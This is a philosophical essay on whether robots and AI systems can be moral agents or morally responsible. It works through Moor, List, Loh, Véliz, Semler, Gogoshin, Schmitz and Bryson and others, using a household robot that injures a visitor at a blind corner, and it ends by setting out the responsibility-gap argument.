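It is risky to decide whether a robot is a moral agent by how it appears. People who know little about a machine have to resort to talk of intentions sooner than the people who built it. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, points out that we say a word processor "believes" we should have used a different spelling. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*, in which we treat something as if it had beliefs and goals because that helps us predict what it will do. Moor recommends the stance for robots, but adds that we can adopt it purely for convenience.

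List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that an intentional agent must have states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. List treats our success in interpreting something as an agent as good evidence that it meets these conditions, but not as what makes it an agent. The household robot plausibly meets them, since it has a map of the house, the goal of getting the tray to the table, and wheels or legs to carry it there.

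List answers the objection that this sets the bar too low by arguing that we already live with agents that have no human mind of their own, namely companies, courts and states. Economists explain what a firm does by its aims and beliefs, which often works much better than listing what each employee wanted. If a description is indispensable to our best explanations, we have a provisional reason to think it true. The pedestrians on a street don't count as an agent by this reasoning, because treating them as one doesn't improve any explanation. List also suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

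But a company gets its moral understanding from its staff. When a board debates whether a redundancy plan is fair, its members know what losing a job is like. List acknowledges that people make up a company but only design and start a machine, and takes this to show that machines can be even more independent than companies. It also means that a robot has no human members whose understanding it can use. The comparison makes a good case that agency doesn't have to come from a single human mind, but it doesn't show that *moral* agency is possible without any human minds.

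List treats moral agency as more demanding than intentional agency, and only tentatively defends the view that some artificial systems might reach it and bear responsibility. Where the stakes are high, he proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems only if engineers have made them function as moral agents or someone has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral machines is too onerous, because they are technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

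### Built-in safety and moral judgement

Moor uses four levels to describe what a machine would need to be a moral agent and not just a purposeful one. He sets them out in the 2007 article and, for general readers, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. The last column of the table applies them to the household robot.

| Level | What it takes | Moor's example | The household robot |
|---|---|---|---|
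| Ethical impact agent | Its actions do good or harm, intended or not | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time | Yes, as the visitor can confirm |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its design includes ethical considerations, usually safety | A cash machine that pays out the right amount | Yes, if it has an emergency stop |
| Explicit ethical agent | It can identify ethical information in varied situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories | Doubtful |
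| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human | There is no good reason to think so |

Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues against Moor that the weaker kinds of ethical agent are not agents at all. That seems right about the watch. If having good or bad effects made something an ethical agent, the London stair that a medieval jury valued at sixpence would be one too. But the objection has less force against explicit agents, which act *from* ethical principles and not merely in accordance with them.

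In the 2007 article, Moor also allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents is sometimes a matter of degree, and that an explicit agent may only act "as if" it had general principles. He thinks explicit agents don't need consciousness or free will. A chess program has neither, yet it plays excellent chess because it gets the relevant information and processes it well. The comparison is fair for choosing the right action, which looks a bit like choosing the right move. It is less persuasive for ethics as a whole, because the rules of chess fix what counts as winning, whereas people who disagree about a moral problem often disagree about what a good outcome would be.

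Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen offer a similar classification in *Moral Machines* (2009), but with two dimensions. *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* explains that they measure artificial moral agents by their autonomy and their sensitivity to values. A hammer has almost none of either. An autopilot has considerable autonomy, but its values are those of its designers. They call this *operational* morality. A machine with *functional* morality can itself assess a moral problem and respond to it. Their example is MedEthEx, an expert system for medical ethics. Human beings are full moral agents. The steps between these levels are gradual.

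A machine can be highly autonomous but insensitive to values, or the reverse. An autopilot can fly for hours by itself while taking account of very few moral considerations. An advisory program such as MedEthEx may take account of many, but it can only give advice, and it isn't a robot in the sense used here because it has no body. The machines to worry about are those that are highly autonomous and insensitive to values, and the household robot at the corner comes close to being one of them.

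Wallach and Allen also discuss the driverless trains of London, Paris and Copenhagen, which are programmed to stop when there are people on the track, even if the jolt may injure passengers. A human driver who braked in that situation would be making a moral judgement, whereas the train carries out a judgement its engineers made long before. The same is true of the household robot if its makers gave it a speed limit near people. To have functional morality, the robot would have to notice that the couple's taste for speed puts at risk a guest who never agreed to it, and slow down even though nobody had written a rule about guests.

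### What "as if" can mean

Wallach and Allen don't claim that a functionally moral machine understands anything in the way people do. They rely on *functional equivalence*: if a system does the work that understanding does in moral decisions, we can treat it "as if" it understood. In the same way, they say, a computer can represent emotions without having any. Loh classifies this as a version of *weak AI*, the thesis that machines can only simulate mental abilities, as opposed to *strong AI*, the thesis that they could really have them. (Other writers, including List, use the two terms for degrees of ability.)

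This approach is attractive partly because we already do something similar with each other. Nobody can directly check that a colleague is conscious or has free will, and Loh notes that we grant other people such capacities without a guarantee that they have them.

But "as if" can mean two things. It can mean that some part of the machine does the same job that fear or sympathy does in a person, which is a factual claim. Or it can mean that people have decided to treat the machine in a certain way, which they can also do with a teddy bear. Only the factual claim supports a claim about agency, and it requires us to say which job we mean. Sympathy makes a person stop when somebody cries out, and a machine with a microphone and a brake can do that too. But sympathy also makes her wonder beforehand whether someone might be behind the corner, apologise afterwards, and hesitate the next time a friend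 asks her to hurry, so a robot that only stops at a cry has the equivalent of one small part of sympathy.

Loh makes the approach more precise by borrowing four kinds of autonomy from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, an idea credited to Wulf Loh:

- *personal autonomy*, the ability to form one's own values, goals and ultimate ends;
- *moral autonomy*, the ability to reflect on one's own moral principles;
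- *rational autonomy*, which is acting on the weightiest reasons;
- *agential autonomy*, which means that one's behaviour is a genuine action and that external factors don't completely determine it.

On this view, people have all four kinds of autonomy, while machines may for the foreseeable future have functional equivalents of only two, rational and agential. For rational autonomy, an algorithm can represent which reasons weigh most. For agential autonomy, Loh suggests that a robot might have an equivalent if it can change its internal states without an external stimulus. Joseph Emile Nadeau went much further. According to Sullins, he held that only a strictly logical reasoner acts freely, which would make robots the first moral agents on earth.

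That last equivalence seems too generous, because an alarm clock can change its state without a stimulus. Loh may also be too strict about moral autonomy. If the standard is functional, we should ask what reflecting on one's principles does, and then look for a machine that does it. A current language model can criticise a moral principle on request, including one in its own instructions. But the criticism normally doesn't change how the model behaves from then on, as it might for a person who comes to think she has been too hard on her children. This is a gap in function, which engineers could try to close. Loh says only that it is hard to see how a machine could achieve the functional equivalent of personal and moral autonomy, and gives no reason why it would be impossible in principle.

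### Does unpredictability make an agent?

Loh also tries to connect these levels to the way programs work. An algorithm is *determined* if the same input always gives the same output. It is *deterministic* if the same input also always leads to the same sequence of states. Every deterministic algorithm is therefore determined, but not the other way round.

Suppose the household robot puts the couple's spice jars in alphabetical order. If it always compares the jars in the same sequence, its algorithm is deterministic. If it starts from a jar picked at random, the steps vary but the shelf ends up the same, so the algorithm is determined without being deterministic. If the same jars can end up in different orders, it is non-determined. Loh's suggestion, which is explicitly tentative, concerns the type of algorithm that predominates in a machine:

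| Type of algorithm | Same output each time? | Same steps each time? | Loh's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Yes | Yes | Closer to a hammer than to an operational robot |
| Determined but not deterministic | Yes | Not necessarily | Operational |
| Non-determined | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Functional |

A random number generator that runs on electrical noise is a problem for this scheme. It is as non-determined as anything can be, yet it doesn't assess moral problems or anything else. The scheme also implies that the robot would get closer to moral agency if it started scattering the spice jars at random.

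The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord made a related point with a robot called PERI. As Sullins describes it, PERI's program determines whether it holds on to a globe, which stands for doing right, or drops it, which stands for doing wrong. PERI could surprise its programmers only if they added a random factor, and then the outcome would be due to chance rather than PERI's choice. Bringsjord concludes that robots can't be moral agents at all. Sullins answers that upbringing, culture and brain chemistry shape people's choices too, so the argument would also rule out human agents. That is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't show that randomness would help make a robot a moral agent. Unpredictability probably isn't what makes people moral agents, since a nurse who can be relied on never to drop a patient is no less a moral agent than one who might.

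The scheme also goes wrong in the opposite direction. A trained neural network is a long calculation with fixed numbers in it, and it can give the same answer every time it gets the same picture of the hallway. It is then determined, and usually deterministic too, even though no programmer wrote its rule for telling a coat from a person. The network learned that rule from examples. A language model, for example, assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software around it normally picks among the likelier ones at random. An engineer can change one setting so that the software always takes the likeliest word. The model keeps everything it has learned, yet on Loh's scheme this change would demote it from functional to operational, or even to something like a hammer.

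Loh seems to care most about learning, since the paper assumes that machines able to learn need non-determined algorithms. Whether they do depends on what we count as the input. If the input is only the command "bring the tea", the robot responds differently in June than in January, so it looks non-determined. If the input also includes everything that has happened to the robot since January, the same history might well produce the same speed at the corner. Learning is therefore compatible with complete determinism. It still matters because it can give a machine rules that nobody chose for it, whether or not those rules concern morality.

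### Kismet, Cog and the self-driving car

Loh applies these ideas to three machines. The first, Kismet, was a robot head from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that could babble, respond to voices, and move its ears, eyes and lips. Its ability to communicate was rudimentary, and it had hardly any judgement and very little autonomy. Loh follows Wallach and Allen in classing it as operational and compares calling it responsible to calling an infant or an animal responsible. But Loh also says that Kismet's algorithms allowed only deterministic results, and by Loh's own algorithm criterion that would put it nearer to the hammer.

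Cog, another MIT robot, had a body that could handle objects. After many attempts, it learned to push a toy car only from the front or from behind, because the car didn't roll when pushed from the side. Nobody had programmed that solution. Loh therefore treats Cog as a weak case of functional morality, or at least a very strong case of operational morality, and compares it to a very young child.

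But Cog learned something about wheels without learning that the car might belong to somebody, or that pushing it into a person's ankle would hurt. Wallach and Allen asked for sensitivity to values as well as autonomy, and this verdict leaves out sensitivity to values. The household robot at the corner is much the same as Cog in this respect, because it has learned how to move and what it learned happened to be dangerous.

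Loh classes self-driving cars as operational. Loh grants that they communicate and judge at least as well as Cog, but says that they lack learning and non-determined algorithms. This is no longer true of the technology, and it was already doubtful in 2019, when developers were using trained neural networks to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles. Still, a car's network typically learns at the developer's premises and stays fixed on the road until the next update, whereas the household robot goes on adjusting in the couple's home. A passenger on a single trip may therefore see no adaptability in the car, though someone who follows the whole fleet for a year will see plenty.

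Two more of Loh's judgements about learning have held up poorly. The first was that machine learning was not yet possible in moral contexts, or only in weakly moral ones. Developers now train language models on huge amounts of human writing, which is full of moral argument, and then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. The second was that machines can acquire experience and situational judgement only if they have bodies, as in projects that model robots such as iCub on child development. Language models learned to discuss moral problems in detail without bodies. A weaker form of the claim may still hold, since judgement in a real hallway may require experience of hallways. Moor was more open to machines learning ethics, and suggested that a machine might acquire ethical insight by training a neural network.

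None of this refutes Loh's conclusion that robots can't yet bear responsibility, but "they can't learn anything about morality" is no longer a good reason for it.

### How to test a robot's moral judgement

Moor wanted to treat the moral competence of robots as an empirical question, with different answers for different kinds of situation. He proposed testing a robot by comparing its decisions with those of people, or by asking it to justify its decisions and assessing the justifications. Because people disagree so much about ethics, he expected justifications to be the more convincing evidence. If a robot's reasons were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, he would accept it as competent in that kind of situation.

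Language models make this method less reliable than it must have seemed in 2007. A model trained on human writing has processed a great many justifications, and it can produce a persuasive one for a decision that came about in some other way, as people also do. Müller wrote in 2020 that expecting an AI system to explain its reasoning would require far more moral autonomy than anyone then attributed to it. Language models now produce such explanations, but this doesn't show that they have that autonomy. A tester would also want to check whether changing the reasons changes the decision. If the model's stated reason for choosing the slow route was a guest, the tester could see whether it chooses the fast one when there isn't a guest.

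A further problem with robots is that the part that talks may not be the part that moves. Suppose a tester asks the household robot whether it is acceptable to take a blind corner at speed when visitors might be there. The language model gives an excellent answer about the interests of people who haven't agreed to a risk, but the control software has learned over months that the corner is nearly always empty. The robot could pass the test, then take the corner at speed that evening and break a visitor's wrist. In Wallach and Allen's terms, the sensitivity to values is in the language model and the autonomy is in the control software, and a written test examines only the language model.

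Asking a robot about a blind corner also tells it that there is a moral problem, and noticing the problem is often the difficult part. A better trial would take place in the couple's own hallway after months of hurried use. The testers would hang a strange coat on the hook, put a padded dummy round the corner, ask for tea and say nothing else. They would repeat this with and without the coat, to see whether the robot slows down because the coat suggests a guest or is just slow that day. Even a perfect result would only cover situations fairly similar to the ones tested. Moor thought the lack of common-sense knowledge was probably the most serious objection to ethical robots, and a private home requires a lot of such knowledge.

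Even if a robot can make a decision competently, it doesn't follow that it should. In Moor's example, a robot might be able to choose a person's next meal well, but she could still reasonably insist on choosing for herself. But after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, where he thought the human relief effort was incompetent, Moor could imagine good ethical reasons for letting a machine decide who gets help first.

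### An agent that nobody can blame

Suppose the household robot passes. It notices guests, weighs their safety against the couple's impatience and slows down, for reasons that actually control its movements. We could then reasonably call it a functional moral agent, or an explicit one in Moor's terms. If it knocked somebody over because it had given their safety too little weight, we could say that it made the wrong moral decision, not just that it malfunctioned.

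Even if a robot counts as a moral agent, we don't have to say that it is responsible for what it does. Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate agency from responsibility, and hold that something can be a source of good or evil without being responsible for it. Moor holds that a robot that falls short of full ethical agency is causally responsible for what it does, and that people can repair or reprogram it if it does badly. Sullins keeps agency and responsibility together. If the answer to all three of his questions about a robot is yes, he expects it to have moral rights and responsibilities, whether or not it is a person. That is a much stronger claim, and merely apparent beliefs and intentions seem a weak basis for it.

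Repairing the robot would make the hallway safer, but it would do much less for the injured visitor, who may want whoever hurt her to see what they did and be sorry. The robot could say it was sorry and take the corner slowly from then on, and on a strict functional view, accepting blame might require nothing more. Most people would probably feel that something was missing. Philosophers who deny that robots can be responsible have tried to explain what is missing in terms of consciousness, acting for reasons, and how a machine came to have its values.

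## Why do many philosophers deny that a robot can be responsible?

Suppose the household robot has broken the visitor's wrist, told her it is sorry, and taken the corner slowly ever since. Philosophers who deny that it is responsible accept that it caused her fall. They mean that it isn't accountable, so she can't fittingly blame it or demand that it answer to her. They disagree about what the robot lacks. If engineers could one day add what is missing, the argument excludes only today's robots. An argument that excludes every possible robot risks excluding some people as well, because it is hard to find something that all responsible people have and no machine could have.

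### Does responsibility need consciousness?

Many people find it obvious that only a conscious being can be responsible. Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, argues for this roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent is accountable for what it does.
2. To be accountable, a being must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong.
3. Both of these abilities presuppose consciousness.
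4. So a robot without consciousness is not a moral agent.

Himma counts a choice as free only if the agent itself directly causes what it does. If somebody injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man hasn't freely chosen what he does next. Knowing right from wrong involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it in plain cases. Anyone with this knowledge can see that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person.

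Himma admits that none of this mentions consciousness. He adds it partly because he thinks it irrational to praise or censure something that isn't conscious, however sophisticated it is, since only a conscious being can feel pride or shame.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, tests the idea with a thought experiment. The article, which appeared in the Canadian Journal of Philosophy, begins with computer scientists who recruit a group of philosophers to help build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it all sorts of sophisticated abilities, but not *phenomenal consciousness*, the felt side of experience that makes pain hurt. (The robot can still have what philosophers call access consciousness, which only means that it can use information from one part of its system in another, for example in memory and reasoning.)

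Semler thinks the team could succeed. Moral agents must be able to act intentionally, which on the standard theory requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Many of these involve no feeling. A woman packing her passport for Zurich can believe that Switzerland is a country without any sensation of believing it, and a teacher can want a whiteboard marker without feeling the desire. Moral agents also need moral concepts, but someone can have the concept of sandpaper without having touched any. When we think about other people's pain, we use a concept that doesn't depend on feeling it.

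These examples leave a gap in the argument because the woman and the teacher are conscious. Any one belief can occur without feeling, but it doesn't follow that a being could have all its beliefs and desires without ever feeling anything, just as a football team can play without any one of its players but not without all of them. Himma still has to explain what feeling contributes to choosing or knowing, though, and the point about pride and shame doesn't explain it. Semler accepts that praise meant to make someone happy would be out of place with the robot, but holds that the robot could still deserve praise. Similarly, we blame dead generals even though they can no longer feel ashamed.

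Himma's argument doesn't rule out that a conscious robot could be responsible, so for anyone who accepts it, whether a robot could be responsible depends on whether one could be conscious. If responsibility required an actual capacity for shame, we would also have to excuse a swindler who is incapable of shame, which most people don't want to do.

### Whose purposes does a robot have?

Deborah Johnson's *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006) is about where a machine's purposes come from. Her argument runs something like this:

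1. A moral agent acts from its own intentions, which it forms freely.
2. A computer system works towards purposes, but it gets them from the people who design and use it.
3. So a computer system is not a moral agent, although it plays a part in what people do.

Johnson wanted moral evaluation to cover the designer, the machine and the user together. She did not consider machines morally neutral, because people build their intentions into a computer, which gives it a purpose that a rock lacks. The household robot, for example, brings tea because the couple want tea and the engineers wanted to sell a machine that fetches things.

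But a purpose can come from someone else and still be mine. A Roman slave worked for his master's purposes, yet he could be responsible for what he did in that work. Children get most of their early aims from their parents. Learning machines complicate the argument further, since nobody chose the speed at which the robot takes the corner. Johnson could answer that the speed only serves a purpose that people gave the robot, which is to get them tea quickly. That is true, but the slave's methods served his master's purposes too. Responsibility seems to depend on whether an agent can question its purposes and refuse to serve them.

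Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives the example of for-profit colleges in the United States, which sell expensive courses that do little for a student's prospects. To find customers, the colleges use algorithms that look for people in the poorest postal codes who have clicked on adverts for payday loans. An employee with this job might wonder whether it was right to prey on vulnerable people, and resign, but the algorithm can't do either.

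If anyone whose purposes come from a maker cannot be responsible, then no possible robot is responsible, but it becomes hard to explain why people with strict parents are responsible. If the argument instead excludes only those who cannot question their purposes, it rules out the college algorithm and probably the household robot, but not every robot that anyone could build. Language models already refuse some requests on moral grounds, but their developers trained them to do so, and one can ask whether the refusal is really theirs.

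### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised two objections in a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons. Together they make this argument:

1. A moral agent must be able to make moral judgements and to act for the right reasons.
2. No set of rules can capture moral judgement, so nobody can program it into a machine.
3. Even a machine that always did what a good person would do would not be doing it for the right reasons.
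4. So a machine can't be a moral agent.

The claim about rules has some force. Véliz imagines a programmer who tells a machine not to make people cry, as a rough substitute for not making them suffer. The programmer then has to add an exception for vaccinating children, and presumably others. Semler replies that this is a problem with how people program machines, and that a moral robot need not follow a rulebook. A language model can handle the vaccination case without a list of exceptions, though it may get an unusual case wrong, as a person may.

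The claim about reasons is harder to answer. Véliz describes a robot that sees someone carrying heavy groceries and offers to take them. She thinks the person's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a *reason*, because the robot has no desire to relieve anyone's aching arms. Semler disagrees, arguing that a robot acts for a moral reason if it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps.

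So the disagreement is about whether anything in a machine counts as a belief or a desire. Semler makes this easier to investigate by dividing responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities: noticing that something is morally relevant, treating it as a reason for or against an action, and changing one's decision when the reasons change. In one of Semler's examples, a man can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or take a longer one and injure nobody. He may notice the bystander and still not count the injury as a reason against the quick path. The household robot could have the same fault if it detects guests perfectly well but treats them as obstacles that delay it by two seconds.

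A robot like that isn't acting for moral reasons, but a different robot might. To exclude every possible robot, the argument would need a theory of desire showing that no arrangement of parts could amount to wanting something. The argument also has to be about whether an agent can act for moral reasons, because moral agents don't always do so. A man who returns a lost wallet to impress his girlfriend isn't acting for the right reason, but he is obviously a moral agent.

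### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves in just the same way, but has no experiences. Philosophers use zombies to argue that consciousness is something over and above the physical world. Véliz uses them to ask whether a being that feels nothing could be a moral agent. A *moral zombie* would give to charity, betray friends and apologise like the rest of us, without any sympathy, malice or remorse. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of the things they do, and argues that neither can be responsible:

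1. To be morally responsible, a being must understand what it means to hurt or benefit someone.
2. Only a being that has felt pain and pleasure can understand this.
3. Algorithms and moral zombies have felt neither.
4. So they are not morally responsible, however well they behave.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and it stops. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has never felt pain. She doesn't require a moral agent to have felt every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But she thinks it must have felt something, or its values are only items on a list with numbers attached. She merges the top two of Moor's four levels because she thinks only a sentient being could identify moral problems and respond to them adequately.

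Semler answers that we often understand the moral importance of things we haven't felt. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters. We can't imagine what pain is like for an octopus, yet we understand why causing that pain would be wrong. Semler also describes a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. If it understands this, it isn't clear why its lack of feeling should excuse it.

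Véliz can reply that everyone in these examples has felt some pain, even if not a refugee's or an octopus's. Semler concedes that nothing in existence has moral understanding without consciousness, and that the claim that something could is somewhat speculative. But if having stubbed a toe lets us understand exile and bereavement, most of our understanding must come from something other than the memory of that pain, presumably reasoning and knowledge about other people, which a zombie also has.

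Véliz's argument excludes every robot that feels nothing, which very probably includes all present ones, but it allows that a robot that could feel might be responsible. She suspects that such a robot would need a body much like ours. As evidence that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency, Véliz points to psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments but feel no remorse or sympathy. But psychopaths do feel pain and pleasure, so if they aren't responsible, feeling isn't enough either. Semler suggests that they may just be bad moral agents, or that they have trouble governing their own behaviour.

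Semler concludes that a robot without consciousness could in principle be a moral agent, or at least that anyone who denies this must now say which necessary ability depends on consciousness. Semler doesn't claim that products now on sale are moral agents. Simple chatbots and cash machines don't qualify, and Semler expects the necessary abilities to be difficult to build. Moral agency also wouldn't make a robot suitable for every job. People could still object to a robot judge, but they would have to explain why sentencing requires a conscious judge.

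### Does it matter how a robot got its values?

The arguments from consciousness, reasons and feeling all name something that robots lack. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, point out that roboticists tend to reply that they can build it into the next generation. So the two philosophers grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers will succeed. They imagine robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their values, and argue that even these might not be responsible:

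1. An agent is responsible only if the values it acts on are authentically its own.
2. A value is not authentically an agent's own if an outside process put it there and the agent can't get rid of it.
3. Every robot must have some value of this kind, or it would do nothing at all.
4. So a robot is not responsible for actions that stem from such a value.

The argument relies on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works on philosophy for twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values without her knowledge. Beth now loves her long days and, when she thinks about it, wholly approves of them. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous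 and Beth isn't. Since the two now have the same relevant psychology, the difference in their autonomy must come from their pasts.

Unlike Beth, a robot had no earlier values for anyone to remove. Mele also describes such a case, in which a devil creates an agent that has certain values from the start and can't shed them. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in that position. A robot that learns by reinforcement, for example, needs a reward function, a formula that scores the results of its actions. Without such an objective, it would have no motive even to learn. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast robots with a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary, but after a crisis gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist.

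An obvious objection is that genes and upbringing shape people too. Hakli and Mäkelä expect this and answer that only a certain kind of shaping undermines autonomy. But they also say the shaping doesn't have to come from an agent, which makes it hard to count humans as responsible. Evolution gave babies a dislike of pain and a need for comfort before they could control anything, and nobody can shed these at will. The mercenary who became a peace activist presumably kept both. If he is responsible because he could revise the values he had built on them, a robot might be responsible in the same way, since Hakli and Mäkelä assume it can reflect critically on its values.

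In a later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä say explicitly that the argument covers any conceivable robot, and they also deny that people and robots could form jointly responsible "hybrid" agents. Mele has since asked, in *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents* (2025), whether responsible agents must have a certain kind of history at all, given that we can imagine fully capable agents who have only just come into existence. A newly built robot would be somewhat like such an agent.

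The closest human case to the robot seems to be a person whom a militia raised from infancy to kill. Most of us would blame him less than we would blame a volunteer, but we would hardly treat him as a weapon. This suggests that a bad history reduces responsibility but doesn't remove it.

### Resentment and the moral community

P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" provides a different way to argue that robots can't be responsible. Strawson used the term *reactive attitudes* for our responses to the goodwill or ill will people show us, such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent it far less.

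Two kinds of information can make it inappropriate to resent someone who has hurt me. One is an excuse, such as that someone pushed him, but he is still a person I could resent on another occasion. The other is that he is a small child, or seriously deranged, and I shouldn't expect from him what I expect from other adults. In that second case I take what Strawson called the *objective attitude*, and think about how to manage, treat or train him. On this view, the moral community consists of those whom we can appropriately hold to its demands.

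The visitor would probably take the objective attitude to the robot, and want someone to repair it or keep it away from her. If the robot is incapable of goodwill or ill will, she has nothing to resent. Philosophers who see blame as communication add that the person blamed must be able to feel guilty and make amends. The robot could make amends by paying for a taxi to the hospital, but it couldn't feel guilty. The visitor might still shout at it, but the theory is about when resentment is fitting, and people can feel resentment when it isn't.

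In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) accepts Strawson's starting point but argues that people ask for much less when they actually hold each other responsible. In one example, a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend's resentment hurts, and the man may keep his next promise to avoid being resented again. But breaking the promise was wrong whether or not the friend ever found out why he did it. The resentment has trained him to behave better without directly making him care more about promises.

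Gogoshin adds that we can't see other people's motives. We rarely ask why somebody did the right thing, so a person who helps only because others are watching gets the same credit as anyone else. When we ask wrongdoers for their reasons, they often make up reasons afterwards. Gogoshin concludes that our practices require only the capacity to follow moral norms reliably, and that a robot with this capacity would be a responsible member of the moral community. Gogoshin calls acting directly from moral reasons "moral autonomy" and considers it a higher achievement, which many people and robots can't be expected to reach.

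The observations are good, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Behaviour is our evidence of people's motives, and we can care about something we know only through evidence, as a doctor reading a thermometer cares about the fever. Excuses show that people care about motives. "I didn't see you" matters a lot to somebody with a bruised hand, even though the behaviour was the same. Gogoshin acknowledges that we look into motives more after wrongdoing, but that is when we have to decide whether to blame someone.

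The proposed standard also gives strange results. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the relevant capacity, which would make a career fraudster less responsible than his honest neighbour. Among robots, the standard counts as responsible those that hardly ever give anyone cause for blame. The household robot might well fail the standard after months of taking the corner at speed.

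Gogoshin concedes that a robot can't feel guilty or be forgiven, so blaming it would leave a "blame vacuum". Gogoshin replies that we already get little satisfaction from holding some people to account, such as those struggling with addiction or mental disorder, and that society needs institutions to stand in for them and help the people they have wronged. Such institutions would also be useful after robot accidents. But when an institution pays the visitor's hospital bill, the institution has answered to her, not the robot.

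### Responsible in one way only

Daniel Tigard's *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) makes a more limited case that robots can be responsible. It uses Shoemaker's distinction between attributability, answerability and accountability. As Gogoshin explains it, attributability depends on an agent's character, answerability on its judgements about what is worth doing, and accountability on its regard for others. A machine with one of these features could be responsible in the corresponding way, even if it lacked the others.

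The household robot has a settled tendency to hurry, which is somewhat like a character trait. If that tendency explains the collision, we might attribute the collision to the robot and not just to bad luck or a slippery floor. The robot is less clearly answerable for the collision. Its language model can generate reasons on request, but they aren't answers in the relevant sense if they played no part in how the robot moved. The robot isn't accountable, because it has no regard for the visitor.

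Tigard's approach lets us avoid giving a single verdict on everything the word "responsible" covers. It also avoids excluding people with unusual psychologies from responsibility altogether, which was Shoemaker's concern. But it may make attributability too easy to achieve. A car can have a settled tendency to pull to the left, but nobody thinks the car is even slightly responsible if it ends up in a ditch. To count as character, a robot's tendency would have to reflect something the robot cares about. Gogoshin raises another objection, that if there is a threshold for being a responsible agent at all, a machine with only one of the three features might not reach it.

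Tigard and Gogoshin also consider robots that learn from people's disapproval, so that scolding one would make it behave better. Blaming the robot would then have a purpose, as scolding a puppy does, but Strawson warned against explaining blame entirely by its useful effects.

### When a machine takes the blame

Schmitz and Bryson (2025) deny that AI systems can be responsible, and their argument in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* doesn't rely on any theory of consciousness. They focus on government offices, where officials answer to their superiors and ultimately to elected politicians. This works because officials care about their rank, income and liberty, and so respond to penalties. Developers can also design an AI system to respond to penalties, but an operator can switch the response off or delete the memory behind it. Floridi and Sanders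 had proposed modifying or deleting artificial agents that misbehave, but Schmitz and Bryson see no more point in calling this responsibility than in saying that we hold a fly responsible by swatting it.

This is a strong reason not to give an AI system an official's job. As an argument about what responsibility is, it proves less. Someone might build a robot whose aversions nobody could easily remove, and a dying official who no longer fears any penalty is still responsible for taking bribes. (Robert Sparrow has a related argument, that nobody can punish a machine because it can't suffer.)

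Schmitz and Bryson warn of an *ethics sink*, a structure in which responsibility disappears because people have mistakenly treated something as a moral agent. In an ordinary responsibility gap, everyone can see that nobody is answering for the harm, but an ethics sink hides the gap because a machine appears to be answering. Suppose an office turns down a woman's claim for a disability benefit. The clerk tells her that the system made the decision, and a polite chatbot apologises and gives her some reasons. She may go home without finding out who chose the system, who checked its results, or who could overrule it.

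Schmitz and Bryson see two likely sources of the mistake. People may take the correction of a machine for a punishment, or they may credit the machine with moral standing because it talks and seems to have feelings. Companies can encourage the second error through design and advertising. Schmitz and Bryson therefore think ethics sinks are avoidable, and they want offices to keep clear lines of human accountability and make sure officials can check whether a system is working correctly. Véliz fears that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them will get away with recklessness.

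That danger doesn't prove that robots can't be responsible. Two burglars can each be fully to blame for the same burglary, and if a robot became responsible, its makers could remain so too. But a company has an interest in suggesting that the robot is to blame instead. The manufacturer of the household robot might write to the visitor that the robot made a poor decision, regrets it, and has since completed further training. Even if everything except the regret were true, she still wouldn't know who decided to sell a robot that learns to hurry in other people's hallways.

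## If the robot is not responsible, is anyone?

The manufacturer could write the visitor a more careful letter. It could leave out the robot's regrets and say only that nobody at the company chose the speed at the corner, predicted it or could have prevented it. Suppose this is true, and suppose the couple and the remote worker have equally good excuses. The visitor then has a broken wrist and nobody to blame for it, although she feels, as most people would, that somebody should have to answer. Philosophers call such a situation a *responsibility gap*. The argument that learning machines create these gaps goes like this:

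1. Somebody ought to answer for the harm.
2. A person has to answer for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
3. The makers and users of a machine that learns lack this control and foresight.
4. The machine can't answer for the harm either.
5. So nobody answers for a harm for which somebody ought to answer.

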